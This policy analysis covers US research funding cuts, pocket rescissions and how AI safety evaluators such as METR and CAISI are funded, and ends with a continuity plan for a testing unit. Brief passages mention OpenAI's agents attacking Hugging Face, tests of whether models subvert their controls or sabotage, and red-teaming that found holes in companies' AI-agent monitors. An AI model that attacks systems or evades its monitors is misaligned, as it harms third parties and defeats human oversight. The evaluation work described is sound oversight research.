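The foundation has also cancelled grants already under way. Environmental Health News' *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times, puts the total at more than 1,600 grants worth about $1.5 billion. Granted AI (2026), a company that sells help with grant applications, counts 1,752 worth about $1.4 billion. Of these, 839 came from the education directorate and 320 from the social and behavioural science directorate. The other directorates, including computer science, lost a total of 593 grants worth about $420 million.

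Neither total shows how many of the cancelled grants concerned AI safety or trustworthy AI. The split by directorate does not help much, because this research falls under more than one directorate. Work on making an image classifier harder to fool would normally come under computer science, while a study of how far people trust a chatbot's medical advice might come under social science.

In May 2025 Zachary Terrell, who worked at the National Science Foundation for the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants that should be terminated". FedScoop reported the message in *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*. A project that measures how often language models invent facts could easily end up on such a list if someone searched for "misinformation", even though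 it has little to do with political speech. Kratsios told Congress in July that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals the foundation funds. A spokesperson later said he had been speaking only for his own office.

Some AI researchers may have gained from the changes. By mid-August 2026 the social science directorate had made 84 new awards, about 11 per cent of its usual number, mainly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Sociology and economics received none. A researcher studying how people use AI systems may therefore have a better chance of funding by presenting the project as AI research, although officials who want to fund AI may not want to fund work on its dangers.

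### How the executive can withhold the money

The least visible method is delay, either at apportionment or while a grant waits for a signature. The clearest account comes from Jennifer Troyer, a former director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. She told NPR (*These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped*, 2026) that awards she had signed were stopped because the health department, the budget office or the White House had objected. They were stuck at a stage she had not known about, called "Status 19", which grants used to pass through in minutes.

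The NIH ran about 44 days behind its usual pace in fiscal 2025 and 42 days behind through early July 2026, but it committed its full budget by the end of both years, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). Year-end totals therefore do not show the delays.

Congress tried to control delays of this kind with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which it passed after President Nixon refused to spend money on programmes he disliked. A president who wants to pause spending must send Congress a message giving one of the reasons the Act permits. Former budget official Bobby Kogan told Talking Points Memo (*Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress*) that disliking a programme is not one of them. But when an agency delays spending by taking longer over its paperwork, Congress receives no such message.

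An agency can also cancel a signed grant and keep what the team has not yet spent. In August 2025 GAO found that the NIH had broken the law by cancelling billions of dollars in research grants, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025). AIP's *The Week of August 17, 2026* (2026) reports that the Justice Department used another way to close programmes in August 2026, when it issued guidance that three NSF education programmes, worth about $104 million, were unconstitutional.

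The president can lawfully cancel money that Congress has appropriated only with Congress's approval. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains the procedure. The president sends Congress a special message proposing to rescind, or cancel, particular sums and may freeze them for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. A bill to approve the cancellation moves quickly, and senators cannot filibuster it. Congress approved about $9 billion of cancellations this way in 2025. If Congress does not pass a bill within the 45 days, the agency must resume spending, and the Comptroller General can sue if it refuses.

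If Congress does not approve a president's request to cancel funding within 45 days, the agency must release the money. In a "pocket rescission", the president makes the request so late that the money expires during the freeze, and researchers therefore lose it if Congress does nothing. Suppose a programme has $10 million that expires on 30 September. If the president asks to cancel it on 1 March and Congress does not act, the agency must release the money months before it expires. If the president asks on 25 September, the money expires five days later, while still frozen. The 45 days exclude longer breaks by either chamber, including the usual August recess, so a request in mid-July can already be late enough for the money to expire.

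President Trump used a pocket rescission in 2025 to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, the first since 1977, according to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*. He used another on 25 September 2026 to cancel $810 million across 11 accounts. That included $567 million for refugees and other migrants, the largest item, and $70 million for international education grants and fellowships. The House had announced nine days earlier that it would be away until November.

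NSF's money is less exposed to this than a one-year appropriation. A request in September 2026 could not have made NSF's 2026 money expire, because that money remained available for another year. The risk comes in the summer of 2027 and will be greater if NSF still has a large uncommitted balance then.

### The legal dispute

The administration argues that the Act lets the president freeze money for 45 days after any request and makes no exception for money that will expire in the meantime. The text leaves room for this argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that believes Congress should never have approved the spending, also says the Act does not address requests made fewer than 45 days before the money expires.

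GAO holds that only Congress can cancel money it has approved. In a letter four days after the September announcement, it wrote that the president "may not force the expiration of budget authority Congress has already enacted". *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the administration, quotes the letter and adds that a request to cancel spending does not suspend the spending law. According to Steptoe, Vought has accused GAO of being "hyper partisan" and of changing its position depending on which party holds the White House.

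GAO's reading seems stronger. A rule that spending resumes unless Congress agrees to cancel it would have little point if the president could avoid the rule by waiting until September. Separately, Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the budget office appeared to have withheld the money for months so that it could cancel it at the end of the fiscal year.

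Even if GAO is right, it is unclear who can enforce the Act. JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025) reports the administration's position that only the Comptroller General may sue under it. On 13 August 2025, the D.C. Circuit agreed that the Act prevented aid groups from bringing their claim. Two weeks later, the court's order in *Global Health Council v. Donald J. Trump* (2025) deleted that part of the opinion, which reopened the question.

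On 3 September 2025, a district judge ordered the government to commit about $10.5 billion in foreign aid before the funds expired, including $4 billion that the president had asked to cancel. On 26 September, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), the Supreme Court let the government keep withholding the $4 billion. In a brief order, the majority wrote that the government had made a strong argument that outside groups cannot sue under the Impoundment Control Act, and cited the president's power over foreign relations. The majority did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful. The dissenting justices argued that the Court should have let the lower courts consider such a weighty question first (Howe, 2025, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding*).

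The 2026 cases concern money spent inside the United States, so the argument about foreign relations should carry much less weight. Six states sued in the last hours of September, as did a group that helps students from migrant families go to college, which wants to save about $25 million. *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump's funding cancellation* (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, 2026) reports that Judge Jia Cobb delayed the expiry of $56 million for housing support on 30 September. Her order was temporary and did not settle the main question.

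This is of limited help to a research team. To save one-year money, the team would need a lawyer, a plaintiff with the right to sue and a judge willing to act before midnight on 30 September. GAO could in principle sue on everyone's behalf, but it depends on Congress for its own budget. In 2025 House Republicans advanced a bill that would have cut that budget by about $500 million and barred GAO from suing under the Act.

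### Paying for a grant up front

NSF used to pay for many grants in annual instalments. According to 文, NSF staff say they can no longer do this in most cases. The foundation now commits the full sum for a new grant at the start, and it has been paying off what it owes on older ones.

An agency can pay a three-year grant of $900,000 in yearly instalments or commit the full amount at the start. If it pays in instalments, the team can rely on the first $300,000, but the other $600,000 depends on two future budgets and on officials releasing the money each time. If it commits the full amount at the start, a late budget or a pocket rescission in the second year cannot affect the grant, because both apply to money the agency has not yet committed. However, the agency could have used the same $900,000 to fund the first year of three teams' work.

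The effect on new teams lasts about two years. Suppose an agency has $9 million a year and has long started ten of these grants each year, so 30 teams are working at any time. The table shows how many new teams it can fund if it changes its method.

| Method | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps paying instalments | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pays new grants up front, old ones in instalments | 3 | 7 | 10 |
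| Pays new grants up front and pays off old ones at once | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle row, the agency still owes $6 million in the first year to the 20 teams that started earlier. That leaves $3 million, which pays for three new grants with $300,000 to carry over. In the last row, it owes those 20 teams $9 million, its entire budget. Either way, ten fewer teams start, and from the third year the agency can again fund ten new teams a year.

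Something like this seems to have happened at NSF. In 2025 the foundation spent its full $8.2 billion, but the budgets of its new projects totalled only about $6 billion, over 25 per cent less than the year before, according to Ross. If the change in method is the main cause, new awards should partly recover once the foundation has paid off its old grants. They will not recover if Congress accepts the administration's request to cut the foundation's budget to $3.96 billion in 2027.

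The foundation says it is concentrating on longer and larger grants. There is a reasonable case for this, since longer funding helps with hiring. Ross is more suspicious and says the administration has paid old grants early to avoid making new ones. It would be hard to tell from outside which explanation is right.

Up-front payment does not protect a team from cancellation. A university normally draws grant money as it spends it, so after one year our team would have used about $300,000. If the agency cancels the grant then, the team can lose the remaining $600,000, just as it would with instalments. Most of the 1,600 or more teams whose grants NSF cancelled also had a signed agreement.

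### Committing early and writing the sum into law

An agency can protect its grants from a pocket rescission by committing the money early in the fiscal year. If it has signed nearly all its grants by June, a president has little left to cancel in September. Programme managers could start with teams whose grants are about to end and who have no other money. A stopgap budget limits how much they can sign in the autumn, and the method fails if their superiors are causing the delay.

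Congress can fix amounts, but its instructions are weaker in a report than in the law itself. In the report that accompanied the 2026 bill, it told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5 per cent from its 2024 level. The social science directorate's 84 awards are hard to reconcile with this, although the number of awards is not the same as the amount of money. The instruction that gives CAISI "up to" $10 million is also not in the law itself.

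A recent case about the Department of Agriculture suggests that it is useful to write funding restrictions into law. The National Law Review's *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 a court in California halted the department's plan to close offices and move staff, because two spending laws barred it from using the money for such reorganisations. Both laws let the department go ahead if the appropriations committees agreed, but the court held that this exception was unconstitutional, which neither side disputed. A binding minimum of the kind that would help CAISI could protect a research programme in the same way.

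A minimum would not settle the dispute over pocket rescissions, because the administration claims the power to freeze any appropriation. Senators Patty Murray and Jeff Merkley tried to close this gap with a bill that would have reversed the September cancellations and banned rescission requests in the 90 days before the money expired. Senator Ron Johnson, a Republican, blocked it. Making research money available for two years or more would achieve part of the same result.

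### What a gap does to a research team

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens to the people in a laboratory when its money arrives late. It covered only R01 grants that the NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. The R01 is the NIH's most common research grant and usually lasts four or five years before the lead researcher has to apply for renewal. About a fifth of the renewed grants had a gap of more than 30 days between the old money and the new, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or longer.

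The study linked grant payments at 33 universities to tax and employment records, so it could follow technicians and students as well as professors. It compared people in laboratories that had a funding gap with people in laboratories that did not, before and after the old grant ended. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, which makes it more likely that the gap caused the later differences.

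The results depended heavily on whether the laboratory had another grant. Among about 4,200 people in laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised the chance of having no job in the United States by 3 percentage points over the next five years. Without a gap, this chance rose by about 8 points in the years after a grant ended, so the gap made the increase nearly 40 per cent larger. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, a gap raised the chance by 6.1 points. About half of those who stopped working in the United States because of a gap appear to have left the country, and most published less. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20 per cent less than they otherwise would have.

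Funding gaps had almost no effect on laboratories with more than one R01 grant. Faculty, tenured or not, also escaped most of the harm. In interviews, lead researchers told Tham and colleagues that they could move salaries to another grant if they had one. One researcher recalled a technician who had already taken another job by the time the money arrived.

These effects are substantial for what looks like an administrative delay, but most people stayed. In a group of 100 students and postdocs, a funding gap would lead about six more to stop working in the United States. That may still be serious for a small AI safety team.

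AI researchers would probably respond differently to a funding gap. The people in the study did not move into better-paid jobs in industry, at least not for long. Because of demand from AI companies, a researcher who can test language models has much better job offers than a biologist whose grant is late, so a gap might cause more people to leave AI teams but do less damage to their careers. A public research programme would still lose about as much when they left. A safety researcher who joins a company may continue similar work there, but may no longer be free to publish it.

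The study also includes only grants that were eventually renewed, so it can't be used to estimate the effects of cancellation. In the study, some laboratories had funding gaps while others received their money on time. In 2026, however, NSF was slow across the board, so a team with two NSF grants could have found both renewals late. A second grant protects a team much better if it comes from another funder and ends in a different year.

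### University bridge funds

A university can keep a team together by paying its salaries until the grant arrives. For a team that costs $300,000 a year, an 88-day gap would cost about $72,000. If a university had 100 such teams due for renewal in one year and a fifth of them had a gap that long, it would need about $1.4 million. It could recover much of this if the grants arrived, because federal rules generally let universities charge a grant for costs from up to 90 days before the award. The university would bear the cost of any grant that never arrived.

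In practice, universities seem to bridge funding gaps less than the sums would lead one to expect. The researchers in the study said that bridge money was usually too small to save jobs, and a grants administrator said universities were more willing to pay for equipment than for continuing salaries. Tham and colleagues also found that gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which they take as a sign that universities fail to cover even short gaps. This finding also suggests that much of the damage happens early, while nobody knows whether the money is coming, so a fund that takes two months to decide would help little.

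A better arrangement would be to pay salaries automatically for 90 days when a team's renewal has passed scientific review but the agency has not yet signed the grant. Staff would know about this before the old grant ended, so they would have less reason to look for other work.

Cancelled grants are too expensive to cover in this way. Replacing the $600,000 that our team would lose after its first year would cost more than eight times as much as covering an 88-day gap, and no federal money would arrive later to repay it. Harvard spent $400 million of its own money on research in fiscal 2026, about a third of its total, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Harvard logs $100M surplus despite 20% drop in federal research money*. It has a $68 billion endowment and still laid off staff. Most universities could offer a team with a cancelled grant only a few months' pay, which might be enough to finish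 an experiment, store the data properly and apply to another funder.

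## Evaluators and researchers funded outside government

During the 43-day lapse of 2025, when CAISI showed no public activity, METR published two reviews of AI companies' safety work. METR is a Californian non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. The first review, published on 23 October, covered how OpenAI had tested its gpt-oss models. The second, published five days later, covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR published an evaluation of another OpenAI model a week after the lapse ended, so it probably did some of that testing while most federal laboratories were closed. Private money therefore kept some work going, although METR was pursuing its own questions rather than doing CAISI's work.

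### Income, reserves and rules

METR received $13.6 million in 2024, almost all from donations, and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million. If it was free to spend all of that on running costs, METR could have operated for 7.9 months without new donations, at its 2024 rate of spending.

METR is much better funded than it used to be. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. In the six months to mid-August 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million, seven times CAISI's annual budget. At $15 million a year, that would last almost five years. But donors may pay their commitments over several years, and METR will probably spend faster than that because its plans are ambitious.

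METR does not accept money from AI companies, or donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), foundations such as Pew and Packard, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. AISI also gives it money, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice, so it has some exposure to public budgets, but not to a lapse in US federal appropriations. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, notes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that turning down the companies' money is harder because METR competes with them for staff.

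METR accepts free tokens from AI companies, in an amount it describes as significant. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge customers by the token. If a company withdrew its free tokens, METR could use donations to buy access to that company's released models, but not to its unreleased ones.

The AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research, takes the companies' money directly. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum took over. The grants continued, and the latest recipients were chosen from over 100 proposals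 (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*), but researchers lost the intermediary between them and the companies. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects and mentions no plan to refill the fund.

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), combines public, company and philanthropic money. It funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, with grants of up to £1 million and occasionally more. AISI says the project started with over £15 million in July 2025 and had reached £27 million when it announced its first 60 awards. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total (Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*). Some of the support is computing time from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, which a laboratory cannot use to pay salaries (Transformer's *UK launches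 £15 million AI alignment project*). British, Canadian and Australian public bodies back the project, so a late budget in one country would delay only part of the money.

### What outside testers cannot replace

The most obvious limit on evaluators outside government is access to unreleased models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese models that anyone can download. CAISI also needs the developer's consent, because its agreements are voluntary, but it can offer to test a model in a classified setting. If a model suggests a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, a government tester with the right clearance can ask whether the suggestion matches a known weapons programme, while a non-profit may have to publish its result without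 that information.

Neither METR nor CAISI can order a company to delay a launch. But CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which can restrict exports and did so in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, according to Transformer. Its tests had little influence that time, but a government tester's findings can at least reach an official with legal power over the model, while METR has to rely on persuasion and publicity.

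More money does not always buy a better investigation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR announced its $71 million the same month, so it probably lacked time, access and trained people rather than money.

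Thieves also target outside testers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A government unit that wants a partner to hold confidential test data during a funding lapse should check the partner's security well beforehand.

### Private money inside a federal agency

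US law makes it difficult for a foundation to keep CAISI itself open. Congress controls agencies partly by deciding how much they can spend, so an agency needs legal permission to add private money to its appropriation. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials to deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, and the agency normally cannot use it without a further appropriation. A separate criminal law forbids outsiders to top up a federal employee's salary for government work, so a foundation cannot simply pay furloughed testers to keep testing for CAISI.

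Despite the ban on volunteers, an agency may generally accept free work from someone who has agreed in writing beforehand to claim no pay, unless the law sets a salary for the job. CAISI could therefore accept advice from a professor on those terms, but not work from a tester whose job is on the federal pay scale.

NIST has unusually broad permission to accept outside help. Its founding statute, as amended, lets it accept research associates and donations of cash and equipment from industry. The Secretary of Commerce may also accept gifts that help the department's work, and can spend them from a separate Treasury fund without an annual appropriation. Money that arrived before 11 December could in principle pay for some testing during a lapse, if the donor's terms and the department's lawyers allowed it. The lawyers might object that the gift would push CAISI's funding above the "up to $10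 million" that the appropriations committees intended.

The Pentagon stretched this kind of power in October 2025, when it accepted $130 million from a private donor towards military pay during the lapse. The gift covered very little of the bill, since a single military payday costs several billion dollars. CAISI is small enough for a gift to make a real difference, since about $700,000 would pay 30 testers for 43 days. But a donor who could keep the whole centre open would also have considerable influence over it, particularly if the donor were an AI company subject to the department's export controls.

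A cooperative research and development agreement is less risky. It lets a federal laboratory accept staff, equipment and money from a partner and contribute staff and facilities, but not money. METR already belongs to the consortium that NIST created for AI safety research, whose members sign such agreements. During a funding lapse, CAISI's share of a joint project would stop, but METR could continue its own share on its own premises if the two had agreed in advance who would hold the data and who could publish.

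### Credits from the companies under test

Britain has accepted company help on a larger scale. Its October Budget package included £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, with £100 million of that to set up a laboratory to study biological threats, including those that more powerful AI could create. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye. The face value of the credits could exceed the government's contribution. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) describes the offer as credits "and access".

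The arrangement benefits both sides. Testing a model thoroughly can take thousands of runs, and if the government paid the normal price, taxpayers would be giving revenue to the companies under test. The credits probably cost the companies less than £200 million to provide. A stock of credits also does not depend on a vote in Parliament, so a late budget would not interrupt the computing.

Credits are still a poor substitute for cash, because they do not pay scientists and the companies set the prices of the work they buy. Neither Eastern Eye nor techUK says how long the credits last or whether the companies may withdraw them. Suppose the laboratory uses £50 million of credits a year, half from each company, and then reports that one company's new model gives dangerous advice about a virus. If that company ended its support, the laboratory would need another £25 million a year to do the same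 work at the same prices, a quarter of its entire £100 million. The laboratory's managers might consider that risk before publishing, even if the company made no threat.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check the company's safety practices, models and training methods. The wording appears in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised the same.

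Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company. Anthropic began giving a METR team access to such evidence in October. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legal material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot block METR's report, but may ask METR to black out information in categories agreed beforehand.

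OpenAI announced a more restrictive programme on 16 November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). If both started when they announced the work, they should still be there on 12 December, when US funding may lapse. Transluce would leave around Christmas and Apollo in March, so neither could be relied on to test a model due out in May.

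OpenAI argues that its assessors' access will help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Two exercises provide good evidence for this. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from Redwood Research, also found several. Outsiders could not have tested these internal systems without the companies' cooperation.

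The critics mainly complain that the companies control too much of the process. OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of a team and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. He quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not for a finding to be redacted simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

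That last right is valuable, but it depends on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but even if OpenAI is right, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful about what they say.

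METR refuses payment for its evaluations, but it can still come under pressure. Gyges argues that it is too close to Anthropic to act as a check, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that it left out some unflattering claims about companies that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. The companies also had a "silent exit option", presumably a right to drop out without METR announcing it. METR seems to have made these concessions because it needs the companies to invite it back.

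Anthropic's terms seem better than OpenAI's, but the Associated Press points out that under both arrangements the company can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. Planners should therefore treat embedded evaluators as a useful addition to a public testing unit, not as a replacement if the unit closes.

### Pooled funds, fixed terms and fees

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks companies to give up some of their control over evaluators. It says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and be confident that their funding will continue after an unflattering report. Several signatories run organisations that would benefit from such funding, but the conditions are similar to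 those people expect financial auditors to meet.

A pooled fund could meet the condition on continued funding. Each company would pay into it, and a board that the companies did not control would choose and pay the evaluators. A company that disliked a report could not punish the evaluator directly. This protection can easily weaken, as it did when the AI Safety Fund's outside manager closed and the companies' own forum took over the fund.

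Companies could still leave the pool, so the contributions need a fixed term. A company might commit for three years and give a year's notice before stopping, which would cover a typical evaluation and leave time to find another funder. It could also issue credits for a stated amount of computing at the start and give up the right to cancel them. It would still have to agree separately to provide access to unreleased models.

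A fee set by law would be more secure than voluntary funding because companies could not refuse to pay it. If each of the six companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI safety accord in September paid $5 million a year, the fees would raise $30 million, three times CAISI's budget. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency funds many of those supervisors through compulsory charges on the banks. It can spend this money without an annual appropriation, so it stays open when appropriations lapse. Banks also cannot make the supervisors leave.

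Charging fees does not always protect an agency from a lapse in appropriations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still has to appropriate the money, so the commission planned furloughs in 2025. The Food and Drug Administration can use fees left from earlier years to continue reviewing medicines during a lapse, but generally cannot accept new applications that require a fee. An AI testing centre funded like the FDA could finish tests already under way but would have to turn away new models.

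Fees can also compromise a regulator if companies can choose their regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees and had a reputation for being more lenient. Congress later abolished that office. A draft US bill described by Transformer would require AI developers to have a licensed outside auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's advice. If developers could choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors would have a similar reason to be lenient. A public body could avoid this by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors.

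### When a donor disappears

Philanthropic funding avoids some of these conflicts but can stop with much less warning than legislative funding. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic programme of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed more than $160 million to projects that included AI safety research. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some researchers lost money they had already planned to live on. Others had been paid, but with money that might belong to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

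A US agency knows when its money may run out, and Congress usually restores the funding within weeks. FTX's grantees had no such date, and nobody had a duty to replace their money, but no law stopped them from working. They could spend their savings, approach other donors immediately and accept help from volunteers, none of which a federal testing unit can freely do. Public funders can also withdraw permanently, as CISA did when it stopped paying for half of the vulnerability database.

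The number of donors therefore matters a great deal. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million in general support from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026 (Epoch AI's *Funders*). A grant that size gives the organisation security for some time but would be hard to replace. METR has many more donors. If it had lost half its income at the end of 2024 and kept spending at that year's rate, its reserves would have covered the shortfall for almost four years. If all its income had come from one donor who left, the reserves would have lasted under eight months.

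A long list of donors offers less protection if their wealth depends on the same industry. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the giving that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, led an early investment round in Anthropic, and METR lists that fund among its supporters. METR's rule excludes money from AI companies and their employees, but evidently not from everyone who has invested in them. If AI shares fell sharply, some of these donors might cut their giving just as the companies were cutting their safety budgets. An evaluator needs some donors whose wealth comes from other industries if it is to survive a market crash as well as a government shutdown.

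## A worked plan for an evaluation unit

This plan is for an invented federal testing unit with a budget of $10 million a year, about the same as CAISI's. The unit employs 30 people at $200,000 each and spends the other $4 million on computing, contracts and running costs. These figures and the plan's task times and values are assumptions, which a real unit would replace with its own. The lapse lengths, legal rules and deadlines are real.

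### Ranking the work

NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) describes a method for ranking work called business impact analysis, although it is meant for computer failures, not missing budgets. Planners first find out what each activity is for and how long it can stop before the organisation fails in its purpose. They then list the people, equipment and data needed to restart each activity, and finally rank the activities.

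How soon the harm arrives matters most. In an example with made-up figures, Swanson and colleagues let invoice processing stop for 72 hours, although that would affect more than 1,000 staff. They allow only 30 hours for a report whose absence would attract press attention.

They also distinguish the longest an activity can stop (its maximum tolerable downtime) from the longest that something it depends on, such as a server, can be out of action (the recovery time objective). The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter, because people need time to catch up once the server is back.

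Suppose a developer will launch a model in 30 days and an evaluation unit needs 16 more days to finish testing it. The unit has 14 days to spare. But after a funding stop, the testers need four days to regain access, check the model version and repeat the last runs. If funding stops today, it has to resume by day 10 for them to finish before launch.

| Rank and task | Longest tolerable stop | Time to restart | Needs | Cost per year |
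|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure upkeep of test data | None | Months, after a theft or loss | 2 staff, guarded servers | $0.7 million |
| 2. Incident advice | 4 hours | 1 hour, with staff on call | 5 staff, secure phones, past results | $1.1 million |
| 3. Pre-release test | 14 days | 4 days | 7 staff, computing, developer's access | $2.2 million |
| 4. Study of a model already on sale | 60 days | 5 days | 4 staff, paid access | $1.3 million |
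| 5. Long-term research | 90 days | 3 weeks | 9 staff, computing, university contracts | $3.7 million |
| 6. Conference | 6 months | 2 months | 1 organiser, venue | $0.5 million |

The remaining $0.5 million pays for a director and an administrator. The plan protects the first three tasks, which require 14 of the 30 staff and $4 million a year, or 40 per cent of the budget. The head of the incident team takes charge while the director is on furlough.

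Upkeep comes first because the unit cannot undo a lapse in it. If the private test questions leak, developers can train their models on the answers and the test becomes worthless. The incident team also relies on the stored results when it advises on what a model can do.

Team leaders will tend to call their own work urgent. Swanson and colleagues advise planners to consult outside organisations that supply or receive a system's data. For this unit, those are the developers and the government's incident responders. A responder who has never used the unit's advice during the first day of an attack might argue for a limit longer than four hours.

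The rank of long-term research is the most debatable. The work can wait, but in the study of late medical research grants, much of the damage to staff seemed to happen early. Someone who expected the researchers to leave within a month would rank their work above studying a model that is on sale. Federal employees are somewhat better off than scientists on grants, because the government has generally given furloughed staff back pay after a shutdown.

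### Why sunk cost and seniority give a worse order

Suppose the unit has already spent $6 million on its research, $200,000 on the conference and $100,000 on the pre-release test. If managers funded activities in order of past spending, research would come first, then the conference, then the test. Research alone would use $436,000 over 43 days, and nobody would answer the incident phone or guard the servers.

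The unit has already spent the $6 million and can't recover it by stopping any task. Managers need to compare what the unit would lose from now on by stopping a task with what it would cost to continue. A test that needs only two more days deserves priority because so little work remains. Past spending can look relevant because the tasks that have used the most money are often the closest to finished. Managers also need to count the cancellation fee for the conference hotel, since the unit has not paid it yet.

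It is better to rank the tasks first and then choose the people who can do them. Ranking staff by seniority would keep the most experienced people at work, which helps if only one of them knows how to run a test, but it would also put the director's research ahead of a junior engineer's server upkeep.

### The size of the reserve

The protected work costs about $10,960 a day ($4 million divided by 365). Funding it through a lapse as long as the one in 2025 would cost $471,000, and funding it through one as long as the 2026 lapse at Homeland Security would cost $833,000.

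The usual federal standard for emergencies would not be enough. It requires agencies to resume their essential functions within 12 hours and continue them from another site for up to 30 days, according to Swanson and colleagues. Thirty days of protected work would cost $329,000, and that money would have run out 13 days before the 2025 lapse ended.

The unit can make its $471,000 reserve last 76 days instead of 43 by running all three tasks for 16 days and then only upkeep and incident advice. The pre-release test accounts for more than half of the daily cost, and the other two tasks together cost $4,930 a day. In this example, 16 days is just long enough to finish the current test, but the unit would have to turn away the next model.

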